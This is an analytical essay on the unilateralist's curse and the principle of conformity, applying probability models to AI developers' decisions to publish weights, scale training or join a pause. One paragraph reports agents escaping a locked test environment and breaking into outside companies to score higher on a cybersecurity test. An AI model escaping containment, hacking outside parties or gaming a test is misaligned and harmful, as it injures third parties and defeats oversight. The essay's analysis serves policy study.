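# Three forms of the principle of conformity and what each asks of an AI developer

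## The unilateralist's curse and the principle of conformity

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an initiative to go ahead too often when each of several actors can undertake it alone and each acts on its own estimate of the initiative's value. Suppose that five companies have each trained an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software, and each is free to release its model. The benefits and harms of a release would fall on everyone and would be much the same whichever company made it. Four of the companies study the matter and conclude that a release would do more harm than good. The fifth studies it just as honestly, concludes the opposite, and releases its model. The other four's restraint doesn't prevent the effects of that release, so the most optimistic company has in effect decided for all five.

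The Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) coined the name in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They define a *unilateralist situation* as one in which each member of a group can undertake, or spoil, an initiative regardless of what the others want. The definition depends only on what the members are able to do, so they may have any motive and need not know who the others are.

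Bostrom and colleagues give both hypothetical and historical examples. In one, a player tells the coach about the team's surprise party. In another, any of twenty countries could cool the earth by spraying sulphate particles into the air; nineteen decide against it and one sprays. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have done so, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia because he thought a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were close to the same discovery and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German nuclear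 threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

### The basic model

The argument uses a simple probability model in which V is the true value of the initiative to the common good. If V is negative, the world would be better without the initiative. No actor knows V, so each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error that is independent of the other actors' errors. A *naive actor* goes ahead whenever its own estimate is above zero.

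If V is negative, a naive actor goes ahead only when its error is large enough to carry the estimate past zero, which means an error greater than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. One actor then wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V) and holds back with probability F(−V). With N actors the initiative stays undone only if every one of them holds back, and because the errors are independent the probability of that is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is therefore

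P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the harm is as large as a single actor's typical error. The model implies that one actor alone goes ahead 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to 29.2% with two actors, 40.4% with three, 49.9% with four and 57.8% with five. Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% with four actors. The exact value is just under 50%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The table also covers a milder harm, a more serious harm and larger groups.

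| Number of naive actors | V = −0.5 | V = −1 | V = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 66.9% | 40.4% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

The five companies in the opening example are a typical case of the failure. At V = −1, there is a 39.7% chance that exactly one company misjudges the sign of the value while the other four get it right. These cases make up more than two thirds of the wrongful releases.

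The result occurs because the highest estimate in the group determines the outcome. The average of many independent estimates tends to lie close to the truth, and closer as the group grows. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result in favour of majority decisions. The highest estimate, however, tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows. Among five actors with errors of the kind just described, it is on average about 1.16 above the true value, so when the true value is −1, the most optimistic actor will on average estimate it at slightly above zero.

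Having more actors makes it much more likely that someone undertakes a bad initiative, but it also makes it nearly certain that someone undertakes a good one. If V = +1, a single naive actor wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but the chance that all five do so is about one in ten thousand.

Grave harms are unlikely to be brought about by mistake only if the errors are small compared with the harm, as in the table, where five actors bring about an initiative worth −2 only 10.9% of the time. The unit of measurement is arbitrary, so what matters is the ratio of the harm to the spread of the estimates. A catastrophe about which honest experts disagree widely therefore belongs in the left-hand columns. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves that the chance of a wrongful initiative approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless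 errors have an upper limit and the initiative is worse than that limit. In that case, nobody ever misjudges it badly enough to act.

### The winner's curse

Economists already knew of a problem with the same structure. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why companies that won drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico earned so little from them. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) sets out their reasoning. Several companies bid for a tract whose oil is worth the same to all of them, and each has its experts estimate that value. The estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and some far too low, and the company with the highest estimate tends to make the highest bid. It wins the tract and loses money, or earns less than it expected.

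Max Bazerman and William Samuelson reproduced the effect with business students in Boston. They ran 48 sealed-bid auctions of jars filled with coins or other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01.

The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse rest on the same arithmetic, but a bidder wants a purchase that is good for the bidder, while the actors in the 2016 model want an initiative that is good for everyone. An overoptimistic bidder pays for its own mistake and may learn from it or go bankrupt. A mistaken unilateral initiative mostly harms other people, so the actor responsible has less chance to learn from it.

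The comparison also shows that the whole argument assumes actors who don't allow for the curse. When it awarded the 2020 economics prize for work on auctions, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) credited Robert Wilson with showing that rational bidders bid below their own best estimate of such a common value because they fear the winner's curse. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this point to the unilateralist's curse. It accepts the formula for P but argues that it describes only naive actors. On this account, a rational actor would consider what it means that nobody else is willing to go ahead, and would hesitate. Bostrom and colleagues agree, and they base one of their three remedies on this reasoning, but they doubt whether people can reason this way in practice.

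The evidence on that is mixed. Thaler reports experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which bidders grew bolder as their number rose, when they should have grown more cautious. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction where theory predicted a profit of $4.68. In a related experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, did no better than students. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Nobel Laureate Richard Thaler's New Take on the Classic Winner's Curse*, Alex Imas, Thaler's co-author on the recent update of his book on the subject, says a likely source of the error is that people forget the others are probably just as smart as they are. But the LessWrong post cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, who found that firms' bidding was impressively rational. Both findings can be true, since people may learn the right caution in a trade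 they have practised for years but not apply it in a new one. A company deciding whether to release a capability nobody has released before is more like the managers in the experiment than an oil firm that has bid in many auctions.

### Selfishness, bias and second chances

Every actor in the model cares only about the common good, and they differ only in the errors they make when estimating an action's value. The fifth company in the opening example therefore need not be greedy or reckless to act as it does. Selfish actors can also do harm, either because what profits them hurts others or because they overestimate their own profit, but those are separate problems that need different solutions.

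The distinction matters because some writers on AI now use the term more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing towards artificial general intelligence, and uses "unilateralist's curse" for its finding that the actors most worried about catastrophe, and about a rival's weaker safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race. That may well be a real danger, but it arises because each side thinks the outcome depends on who gets there first, whereas in the 2016 model an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. A remedy for honest disagreement about V will therefore not necessarily reduce the incentive to race.

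The curse arises even when estimates are unbiased, as in the model, where errors are as likely to be too low as too high. A general tendency to optimism would make matters worse, but it would affect a lone actor too. Pessimism gives only limited protection. If every actor's estimates ran half a unit too low, a single actor would wrongly undertake an initiative worth −1 only 6.7% of the time, but five such actors would still bring it about 29.2% of the time. Similarly, the students bidding on the coin jars undervalued them on average, but the highest bidder still overpaid.

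The curse is milder when someone can undo the act. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, while one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall the copies. Bostrom and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from reversibility. Undoing a mistake takes resources, the damage may come before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may each waste a great deal of effort and resources doing and undoing the same thing.

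### Spoiling

A single actor can also block an initiative that needs everyone's participation by not taking part, which Bostrom and colleagues call *spoiling*. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world will weep for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Their modern examples include treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them, and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, although they grant that some vetoes reflect national interest more than any view of the common good.

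The same mathematics applies with the sign reversed. Suppose our five companies consider a joint pause in training larger models, which works only if all five join and has a true value of +1. Each company has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking the pause harmful, so the chance that at least one refuses is 57.8%. With no change in anyone's motives or competence, the same group can be too quick to release, because the most optimistic member decides, and too slow to agree on restraint, because the most pessimistic member decides. General advice to "be cautious" is therefore a poor cure, because a company that stays out of a worthwhile pause may believe it is being cautious.

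### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the *principle of conformity* for anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation". Under this principle, such an actor should reduce their "likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to the level that "*ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse".

A policy *lifts the curse* if the curse would no longer cause too many or too few initiatives once everyone in unilateralist situations followed the policy. *Ex ante* means "beforehand", so the test is what one should expect from the policy before knowing the outcome. An actor may follow the principle faithfully and still release something harmful or hold back something good, just as someone following a sound betting rule still loses some bets.

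The principle therefore requires a particular amount of restraint. If all five companies refused to release anything that another company opposed, they would eliminate the surplus of bad releases but might create a shortage of good ones. The model gives a sense of the right amount. Bostrom and colleagues consider the curse lifted when one arbitrarily chosen member decides for the whole group, since the group then errs no more often than a single actor would. At V = −1, that actor would wrongly go ahead 15.9% of the time. For five actors deciding separately to match that rate as a group, each would have to cut its own chance of going ahead from 15.9% to about 3.4%. No actor can apply this number directly, because none knows V, but it shows how large the correction is even in a small group.

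One objection to the principle is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the opinion of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have improved the past. They reply in part that successful rebels are easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that earlier societies had a strong bias towards obedience, which the curse may have usefully offset. Where such a bias survives, the principle could make things worse, so they claim only a *prima facie* case for it, which holds where the pressures towards unilateral action are stronger than the pressures against it.

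Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory and asks when it matters in practice. He argues that institutions often already guard against the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since many later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. The curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, and he names three areas: small chances of extreme harm, activities that governments regulate badly, and new technologies. Because there is little data on extreme harms, people's estimates depend heavily on their models and vary widely, which means larger errors in the formula. Armstrong placed future artificial intelligence in all three areas. His argument depends on how much regulation has appeared since 2016, but it gives a better reason to apply the principle to AI than the fact that several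 companies are building it.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply with the principle. Under *collective deliberation*, the actors share their evidence and reasoning before any of them decides. Under *epistemic deference*, which they call the meta-rationality model, an actor adjusts its own estimate to account for what its peers think or would think. Under a *moral norm of restraint*, their moral deference model, an actor keeps its own estimate but follows a group rule on whether to act. They think the best choice depends on how sophisticated the actors are, how well they can communicate and coordinate, and what laws and conventions already exist.

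For AI, the actors are mainly *frontier developers*, companies able to train models at or near the highest level of capability. According to the National Law Review, California law draws the line by computing power, covering anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers face two kinds of choice that affect everyone, though how well either fits the assumptions behind the unilateralist's curse is a separate question.

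A *release decision* is the choice whether, when and to whom to make a trained model available. This is wider than the statute's term "deploy", which excludes access given to others mainly to develop or evaluate the model, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. A *scaling decision* is the choice whether to train a more capable model, or to use one to speed up AI research. It comes earlier, and the public may never learn of it. In one recent case the public did, because Anthropic's chief executive announced it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

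## Which decisions of an AI developer the principle covers

The calculations behind the unilateralist's curse rest on four assumptions: one actor is enough to bring about the effect, the effect has the same value whoever brings it about, the actors aim at the common good, and their errors are at least partly independent, so one actor can be wrong where the others are right. Few of an AI developer's decisions satisfy all four. When an assumption fails, the problem changes in size and sometimes in nature.

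### How much each premise matters

The curse depends heavily on a single actor being able to go ahead alone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, describes a variant in which no advocate can start a movement alone but any two can. In the basic model, with V = −1 and five naive actors, the chance that at least two go ahead is 18.1%, compared with 57.8% for at least one. This is only slightly higher than the 15.9% chance when a single actor decides. The protection weakens as the group grows, and with ten actors the chance that at least two go ahead is 48.7%.

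If an initiative's value depends on who carries it out, there is no single V for everyone to estimate. The same essay points out that the actors most prone to misjudging an initiative are also likely to carry it out badly, so the initiatives that go ahead by mistake will tend to be the more harmful versions.

AI developers hire from one another, read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors overlap. Bostrom and colleagues accept in the 2013 version of their paper that real actors probably share some information. If the five actors have half the variance of their errors in common, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead falls from 57.8% to about 41%. It falls to the single actor's 15.9% only if their errors are identical. One objection in the discussion of *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, that the analysis fails altogether if errors are not independent, is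 therefore too strong as a claim about the curse itself. Overlap is also dangerous in another way, because when everyone makes the same mistake, nobody in the group can correct it.

### Commercial interest

Developers want revenue and market share as well as the common good. A simple model of this adds a constant to every estimate. Suppose that a release is worth −1 to the world, but the prospect of profit makes it look half a unit better to each company. A company then goes ahead if its error exceeds 0.5, instead of 1. A single company does so 30.9% of the time instead of 15.9%, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. One company with a commercial interest can cause most of this increase. If it adds a full unit to its estimate and the other four have no commercial interest, the chance is 74.9%.

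If all five companies corrected for their own interest by going ahead only when their estimates exceeded 0.5, the chance would merely return to 57.8%.

The size of the constant depends partly on the law. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the release decisions of a private laboratory that maximises its profit minus only the share of the harm that it bears itself. Liability rules increase that share, which makes the constant smaller. They could even make it negative for a company that would pay for all the harm but earn little from the benefits.

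The principle of conformity covers a company that means well but lets its interests influence its judgment, which it may not notice, but not one that knowingly accepts public harm for profit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes an example from court records, dating from OpenAI's early years as a non-profit. In September 2017, the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that, during negotiations over who would control a new company, they had let the idea of financial return within two or three years drive their decisions.

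### Four decisions

The table applies the premises to four decisions. The first two are release decisions, and the others are scaling decisions.

| Decision | Is one actor enough? | Same value whoever acts? | Aim at the common good? | Independent errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Yes, and nobody can recall the copies | Mostly, since users can remove the developer's safeguards | Mixed: the developer gives away something it could sell, but gains users and influence | Partly: developers run similar tests |
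| Offering a model through a controlled service | Yes, but the host can withdraw it | No, it depends on the host's safeguards | Mixed: the service brings in revenue | Partly: developers run similar tests |
| Starting a larger training run | Only if the model leaks, causes harm during testing or spurs rivals on | No, it depends on security and testing | Mixed: the model may be the next product | Partly: forecasts rest on similar trends |
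| Using a model internally to speed up AI research | Perhaps, if the process runs out of control | No, it depends on how closely staff supervise the model | Mixed: speed is a competitive advantage | More so: much of the evidence is secret |

The principle best fits the decision to publish a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such a release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Users can remove its safeguards by further training and share the altered version, and a fix for a newly discovered flaw reaches only those who choose to install it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has published weights itself, so these points are hard to dismiss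 as a competitor's complaint. Websites can take down their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep their copies.

A developer who wrongly waits can still publish next month, but one who wrongly publishes cannot undo it. The principle applies to publishing because V is uncertain and one developer can decide for everyone. This doesn't show that publishing is bad, and Tse and colleagues list substantial benefits, including independent safety research, private use on local machines and less concentration of power.

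The principle fits a controlled service less well. The host can monitor use, repair the model for every customer at once and withdraw it, so a mistaken release does less lasting damage. Two companies offering equally capable models may also do very different amounts of good or harm, depending on whom they serve and what they refuse. But the host's control is limited. Commey notes that a well-resourced adversary may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or "distil" the model by training another to imitate its answers. Shutting down the original service would not remove a rival's imitation.

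One developer's larger training run can harm others even before the company releases the result. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. But the harm depended on how OpenAI had built its test environment, so the value of a training run depends on who carries it out. Much of a run's wider effect also comes from rivals speeding up in response, which is a problem of competition more than of mistaken estimates.

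Internal use is the hardest decision to classify. Axios reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code by June 2026, when Anthropic warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Amodei proposes legal speed limits to keep this process, known as recursive self-improvement, from running to completion. If it could run out of control at one company and affect everyone, one developer's decision would be enough to cause the harm and, like publishing weights, would be hard to undo. If it only put one company several months ahead, the situation would be closer to an ordinary race. Developers disagree about which is more likely, and each relies partly on results it keeps private, so their errors are probably more independent than in a release decision, and the unilateralist's curse is probably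 stronger.

### The curse and the race

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, is an early description of the race as a collective action problem. It assumes that safety work takes time and that coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals become less likely to win, so they cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems, and all of them would have preferred to keep their standards.

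Askell and colleagues express the choice in terms of four payoffs. To cooperate is to maintain an acceptable level of safety work. A company receives *a* if both it and its rival cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival cooperates and *d* if neither does. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

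If a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, no value of p satisfies the inequality, so both companies cut corners and receive 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. But if exploiting a careful rival is so dangerous that it has a lower payoff than mutual care, with a = 4, c = 3 and the other values unchanged, cooperation is the better choice whenever p is above one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it better describes a race between states to build superintelligence, because the race itself is so dangerous.

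Models of the race differ on how far danger restrains it. Askell and colleagues expect close rivals to find cooperation harder, since each gains more by cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, finds that both are most likely to find a pause rational when they are nearly level, provided that the potential cost of catastrophe outweighs what they expect to gain from the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic, and assumes that the race has already begun and that the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt leader and follower equally, so its cost cancels out when a company compares leading with following, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. This result depends on the assumption that holding back does not make a catastrophe less likely. If restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more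 likely, the costs no longer cancel.

The race and the curse can occur separately. If every developer learned the true value of V, the curse would disappear because nobody would overestimate it. The race would continue, since developers who agreed about the danger would still gain by getting ahead. If instead every developer became purely altruistic but remained uncertain about V, nobody would race for profit, but the most optimistic would still release too often.

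In 2026 people inside the companies mostly described a race. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Better estimates would do little to relieve that pressure. But people who agree that the field is moving too fast may still disagree about a particular release, so developers can face both problems at once.

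### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Developers who go ahead despite the danger often reply that AI will be developed anyway, that it is better for them to develop it before someone else does, or both. Sam Altman made both arguments in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, which Internal Tech Emails also reproduces. He thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

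An actor who claims that someone else will act accepts that one actor is enough to bring about the effect, but denies that their own choice makes a difference. The prediction may well be sound. With five naive actors and V = −1, the chance that at least one of the other four goes ahead is 49.9%, and with twenty actors, the chance for the other nineteen is 96.2%.

The prediction that someone else will release an equivalent model is a weaker reason to go ahead than it looks. If someone else is certain to release one at the same time, a company's own release neither harms nor benefits the world, and only private gain counts in its favour. If someone else is only likely to, the company's choice matters only in the *decisive case*, in which nobody else would go ahead. In that case the prediction is false, and everyone else's restraint suggests that the release is a mistake. A high chance that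 someone else will release a model makes the decisive case less likely, but it doesn't make a bad release any better.

The reply succeeds only if acting now would do some good that a later release by someone else would not. Commey models how long a company delays different groups by withholding an AI model. In the illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies need 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. The model implies that after one year about 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be without one. An immediate release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also supply opportunistic attackers, who would gain almost the full capability because they have little chance of finding a substitute on their own. Commey concludes that quick substitution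 by attackers does not by itself justify release. The benefit to defenders must also outweigh the added misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the model.

How soon a substitute will arrive is partly a question of fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If a developer holds back a model's weights, a comparable open model will therefore often appear within months, and the case for waiting depends on what defenders could do in that time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge the risk of open models against existing alternatives. This is reasonable for a single release, but if each developer compares its model only with the last one published, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that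 no developer considered.

The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose all five companies think a release would be harmful, but each expects another to go ahead and sees no point in losing the business. All five may then release a model that none of them thinks is good for the world. This is worse than the curse, which requires at least one company to think the release is good. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) suggests that such reasoning has limits. In an experiment, participants became more inclined to take a selfish action when they could tell themselves that someone else would otherwise take it, but only where no social norm classed the action as immoral.

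### "It is better that a careful company leads"

The other reply is that the value depends on who acts. Frazier (2026) quotes Anthropic's version, which the company calls a "calculated bet", in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others who care less about safety.

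The objection to the model is a fair one, since the value of most of a developer's decisions does depend on who makes them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the extra incentive this creates. Let D be the cost of a catastrophe, and let π be the probability that a developer's system is safe. A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival sees an added benefit in going first, equal to

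D × (π_self − π_rival)

The paper calls this the saviour premium. If a company puts its own chance of success at 95% and its rival's at 90%, the premium is 5% of the loss from a catastrophe, which may be far more than any commercial gain.

The company must actually be the more careful one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as each justifying their place in the race by believing that their own approach to safety is better. They cannot all be right. People tend to favour their own ideas, so the company most eager to lead may be the one that most overestimates its own care. This reintroduces the curse through the estimate of π_self. Even OpenAI's founders were unsure whether to trust one another. In the 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that the head of Google's AI laboratory could create a dictatorship, but they also feared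 that the proposed structure would let Musk do the same.

Leading must also change what other companies do. AI developers do not usually displace each other, and one company's careful release doesn't stop another's careless release later. A careful company could prevent harm by taking a careless one's place if only one company could ever build a dangerous system. Amodei says that a leading company can influence others to adopt better practices, because the companies compete for the same recruits and customers. He denies that the aim is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He reports that rivals take more interest in a practice once a few candidates have named it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is the testimony of a chief executive who, as Frazier observes, has a significant financial stake in the company.

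Finally, the gain from being ahead must exceed the harm from going faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. This acceleration can quickly use up the advantage of having a careful company in the lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the chance of a safe system after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. Suppose a careful company learns at a rate of 0.5 a year and its rival at 0.4. After five years, the careful company would have a 91.8% chance of a safe system and the rival 86.5%. But if the careful company's lead brings its own launch forward to year four, its chance is also only 86.5%, so the world is no safer than if the rival had launched in year five.

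### Refusing to join a pause

Any one developer can spoil a joint pause that needs them all, so the principle of conformity applies to refusing to join as well as to going ahead. Commercial interest increases this danger too. If lost revenue makes a pause worth +1 look half a unit worse to each of five companies, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. A pause that still worked without one of the companies would be much more robust, since the chance that two or more refuse is 18.1% without the commercial bias and 48.9% with it.

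Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the principle applies differently to the two objections. "Infeasible" is largely a prediction that others will not take part. If that is correct, one more refusal does not prevent a pause, but a company could still offer to pause on condition that all the others do. It would lose little by offering if they declined, provided that it could verify whether they had stopped. "Undesirable" is an estimate of V. A company that holds this view should consider what it would mean if every other developer were ready to pause and it alone refused. Their agreement would be evidence that it is too pessimistic about pausing, just as their restraint would be evidence against a release that it alone favours.

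The principle doesn't oblige a company to join whatever its competitors agree on. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. The bosses may believe that they serve the common good, and if they applied the principle among themselves, they would help preserve the cartel. Askell and colleagues note that a price war hurts companies but mostly benefits their customers. A developer may therefore reasonably refuse a pause that would mainly protect the leading companies, because the value that matters is the value to everyone, including people who have no say in the agreement.

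## Pooling evidence and judgment before a decision

In collective deliberation, actors share their evidence and reasoning before any of them decides, in the hope of arriving at similar estimates. In the opening example, the fifth company would explain to the other four why it expects a release to do good, and they would explain why they expect harm. All five would then reconsider before any of them released a model.

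Political theorists use "deliberation" more broadly. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, defines it as a communicative procedure that aims at substantive, balanced and civil discussion, typically before a collective decision. In some of the arrangements he describes, the discussion leads directly to a decision, and in others people talk and then vote. Companies in a unilateralist situation make no collective decision. Each remains free to act alone after the discussion, so talking helps only if it changes the mind of the most optimistic company.

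### Why pooling works

Suppose the five companies share everything they know and all adopt the average of their estimates. If their errors are independent, one company's overoptimism will often cancel another's overpessimism. The average of N independent errors, each with standard deviation s, has a standard deviation of s/√N. For five companies with s = 1, that is about 0.45.

If V = −1, the group wrongly goes ahead only when the average error exceeds 1, more than twice its standard deviation. This happens 1.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when each company acts on its own estimate. If V = +1, the group goes ahead 98.7% of the time. Letting a single company decide for everyone would be enough to lift the curse, but that company would get either case right only 84.1% of the time, so full pooling does more than the principle of conformity requires. Pooling also reduces the chance of spoiling,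 where someone wrongly refuses and a joint pause worth +1 fails, from 57.8% to 1.3%.

These figures assume that the estimates converge completely. If each company moved only halfway from its own estimate to the average, at least one of the five would wrongly go ahead about 20% of the time. That is much better than 57.8%, but still worse than letting one company decide for all.

A simple average is the best way to combine estimates only if they are equally reliable, and the company that trained a model has usually tested it far more than its rivals have. Suppose the error in that company's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other four companies' errors still have a standard deviation of 1. If the company relied only on its own estimate, it would wrongly go ahead 2.3% of the time. A simple average of all five estimates reduces this to 0.8%, and an average that gives the more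 reliable estimate more weight reduces it to 0.2%. Even a developer that knows its model much better than anyone else can therefore make fewer mistakes by taking other companies' estimates into account.

### When companies make the same mistakes

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding companies shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The table gives the chance that a group that pools fully still goes ahead when V = −1.

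| Correlation between errors | 2 companies | 5 companies | 10 companies | Very many companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 12.4% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| 0.8 | 14.6% | 13.8% | 13.5% | 13.2% |

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five companies that pool their estimates go ahead wrongly 9.8% of the time. This is far better than the rate of about 41% for the same five acting separately, but more than seven times the rate for independent errors. Adding more such companies could not bring the rate below 7.9%, which two companies with independent errors would achieve by themselves. A developer therefore learns more from one peer that tests models in a different way than from many that run the same benchmarks. Agreement among companies that all relied on the same test is weak evidence that they are right.

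### What talking cannot solve

Bostrom and colleagues describe collective deliberation as a first line of defence but explain why it may not be enough. Communication takes time and money, and the actors may not be able to identify one another. The information may be dangerous to spread. Even people who have seen the same evidence and discussed it thoroughly may disagree.

One of the paper's historical cases shows how these obstacles combine. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite without proper public scrutiny. The governments could not have deliberated with the staff before learning who they were, and a frank discussion would have confirmed the secret. Similarly,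 a developer that finds a way to strip the safeguards from a certain kind of model may have to teach its rivals the method to convince them that releasing such models is dangerous. A secure channel between a few companies makes this safer, but the most optimistic developer may be among those left out.

Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The scientists disagree even though they all know the basic facts about the virus.

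Evidence from real discussions also suggests that disagreement tends to persist. List describes Deliberative Polling, in which organisers interview 130 to 350 randomly chosen people about a policy issue, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of discussion and interview them again. Participants tend to change their opinions and become better informed, but they do not normally become unanimous. AI developers are experts and could talk for longer, but some of their disagreements are about forecasts that no current test can settle, such as how quickly defenders will make use of a new capability.

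### When discussion improves a group's judgment

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for majority decisions. List explains that it assumes every voter has the same better-than-random chance of being right and that voters' errors are independent. The theorem makes discussion look useless, because a large group finds the truth without it, or even harmful, because people who talk to one another are no longer independent.

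Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, replace this picture with a model of how evidence spreads. There are two options, 1 and −1, and the correct one, x, is equally likely to be either. Each of a fixed set of sources, such as test results or arguments, yields a number drawn from a bell curve with mean x and standard deviation σ. Each person has some of the sources, adds up their numbers and favours option 1 if the total is positive. In a discussion, people share each of their sources with some probability, and the others absorb what they hear with some probability.

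The best possible opinion would use every source. If there are k sources, it is correct with probability

Φ(√k / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With five sources and σ = 2, this is 86.8%. No group can do better, however large it is and however long it talks, because the evidence itself may mislead. The last column of the table above shows the same kind of limit.

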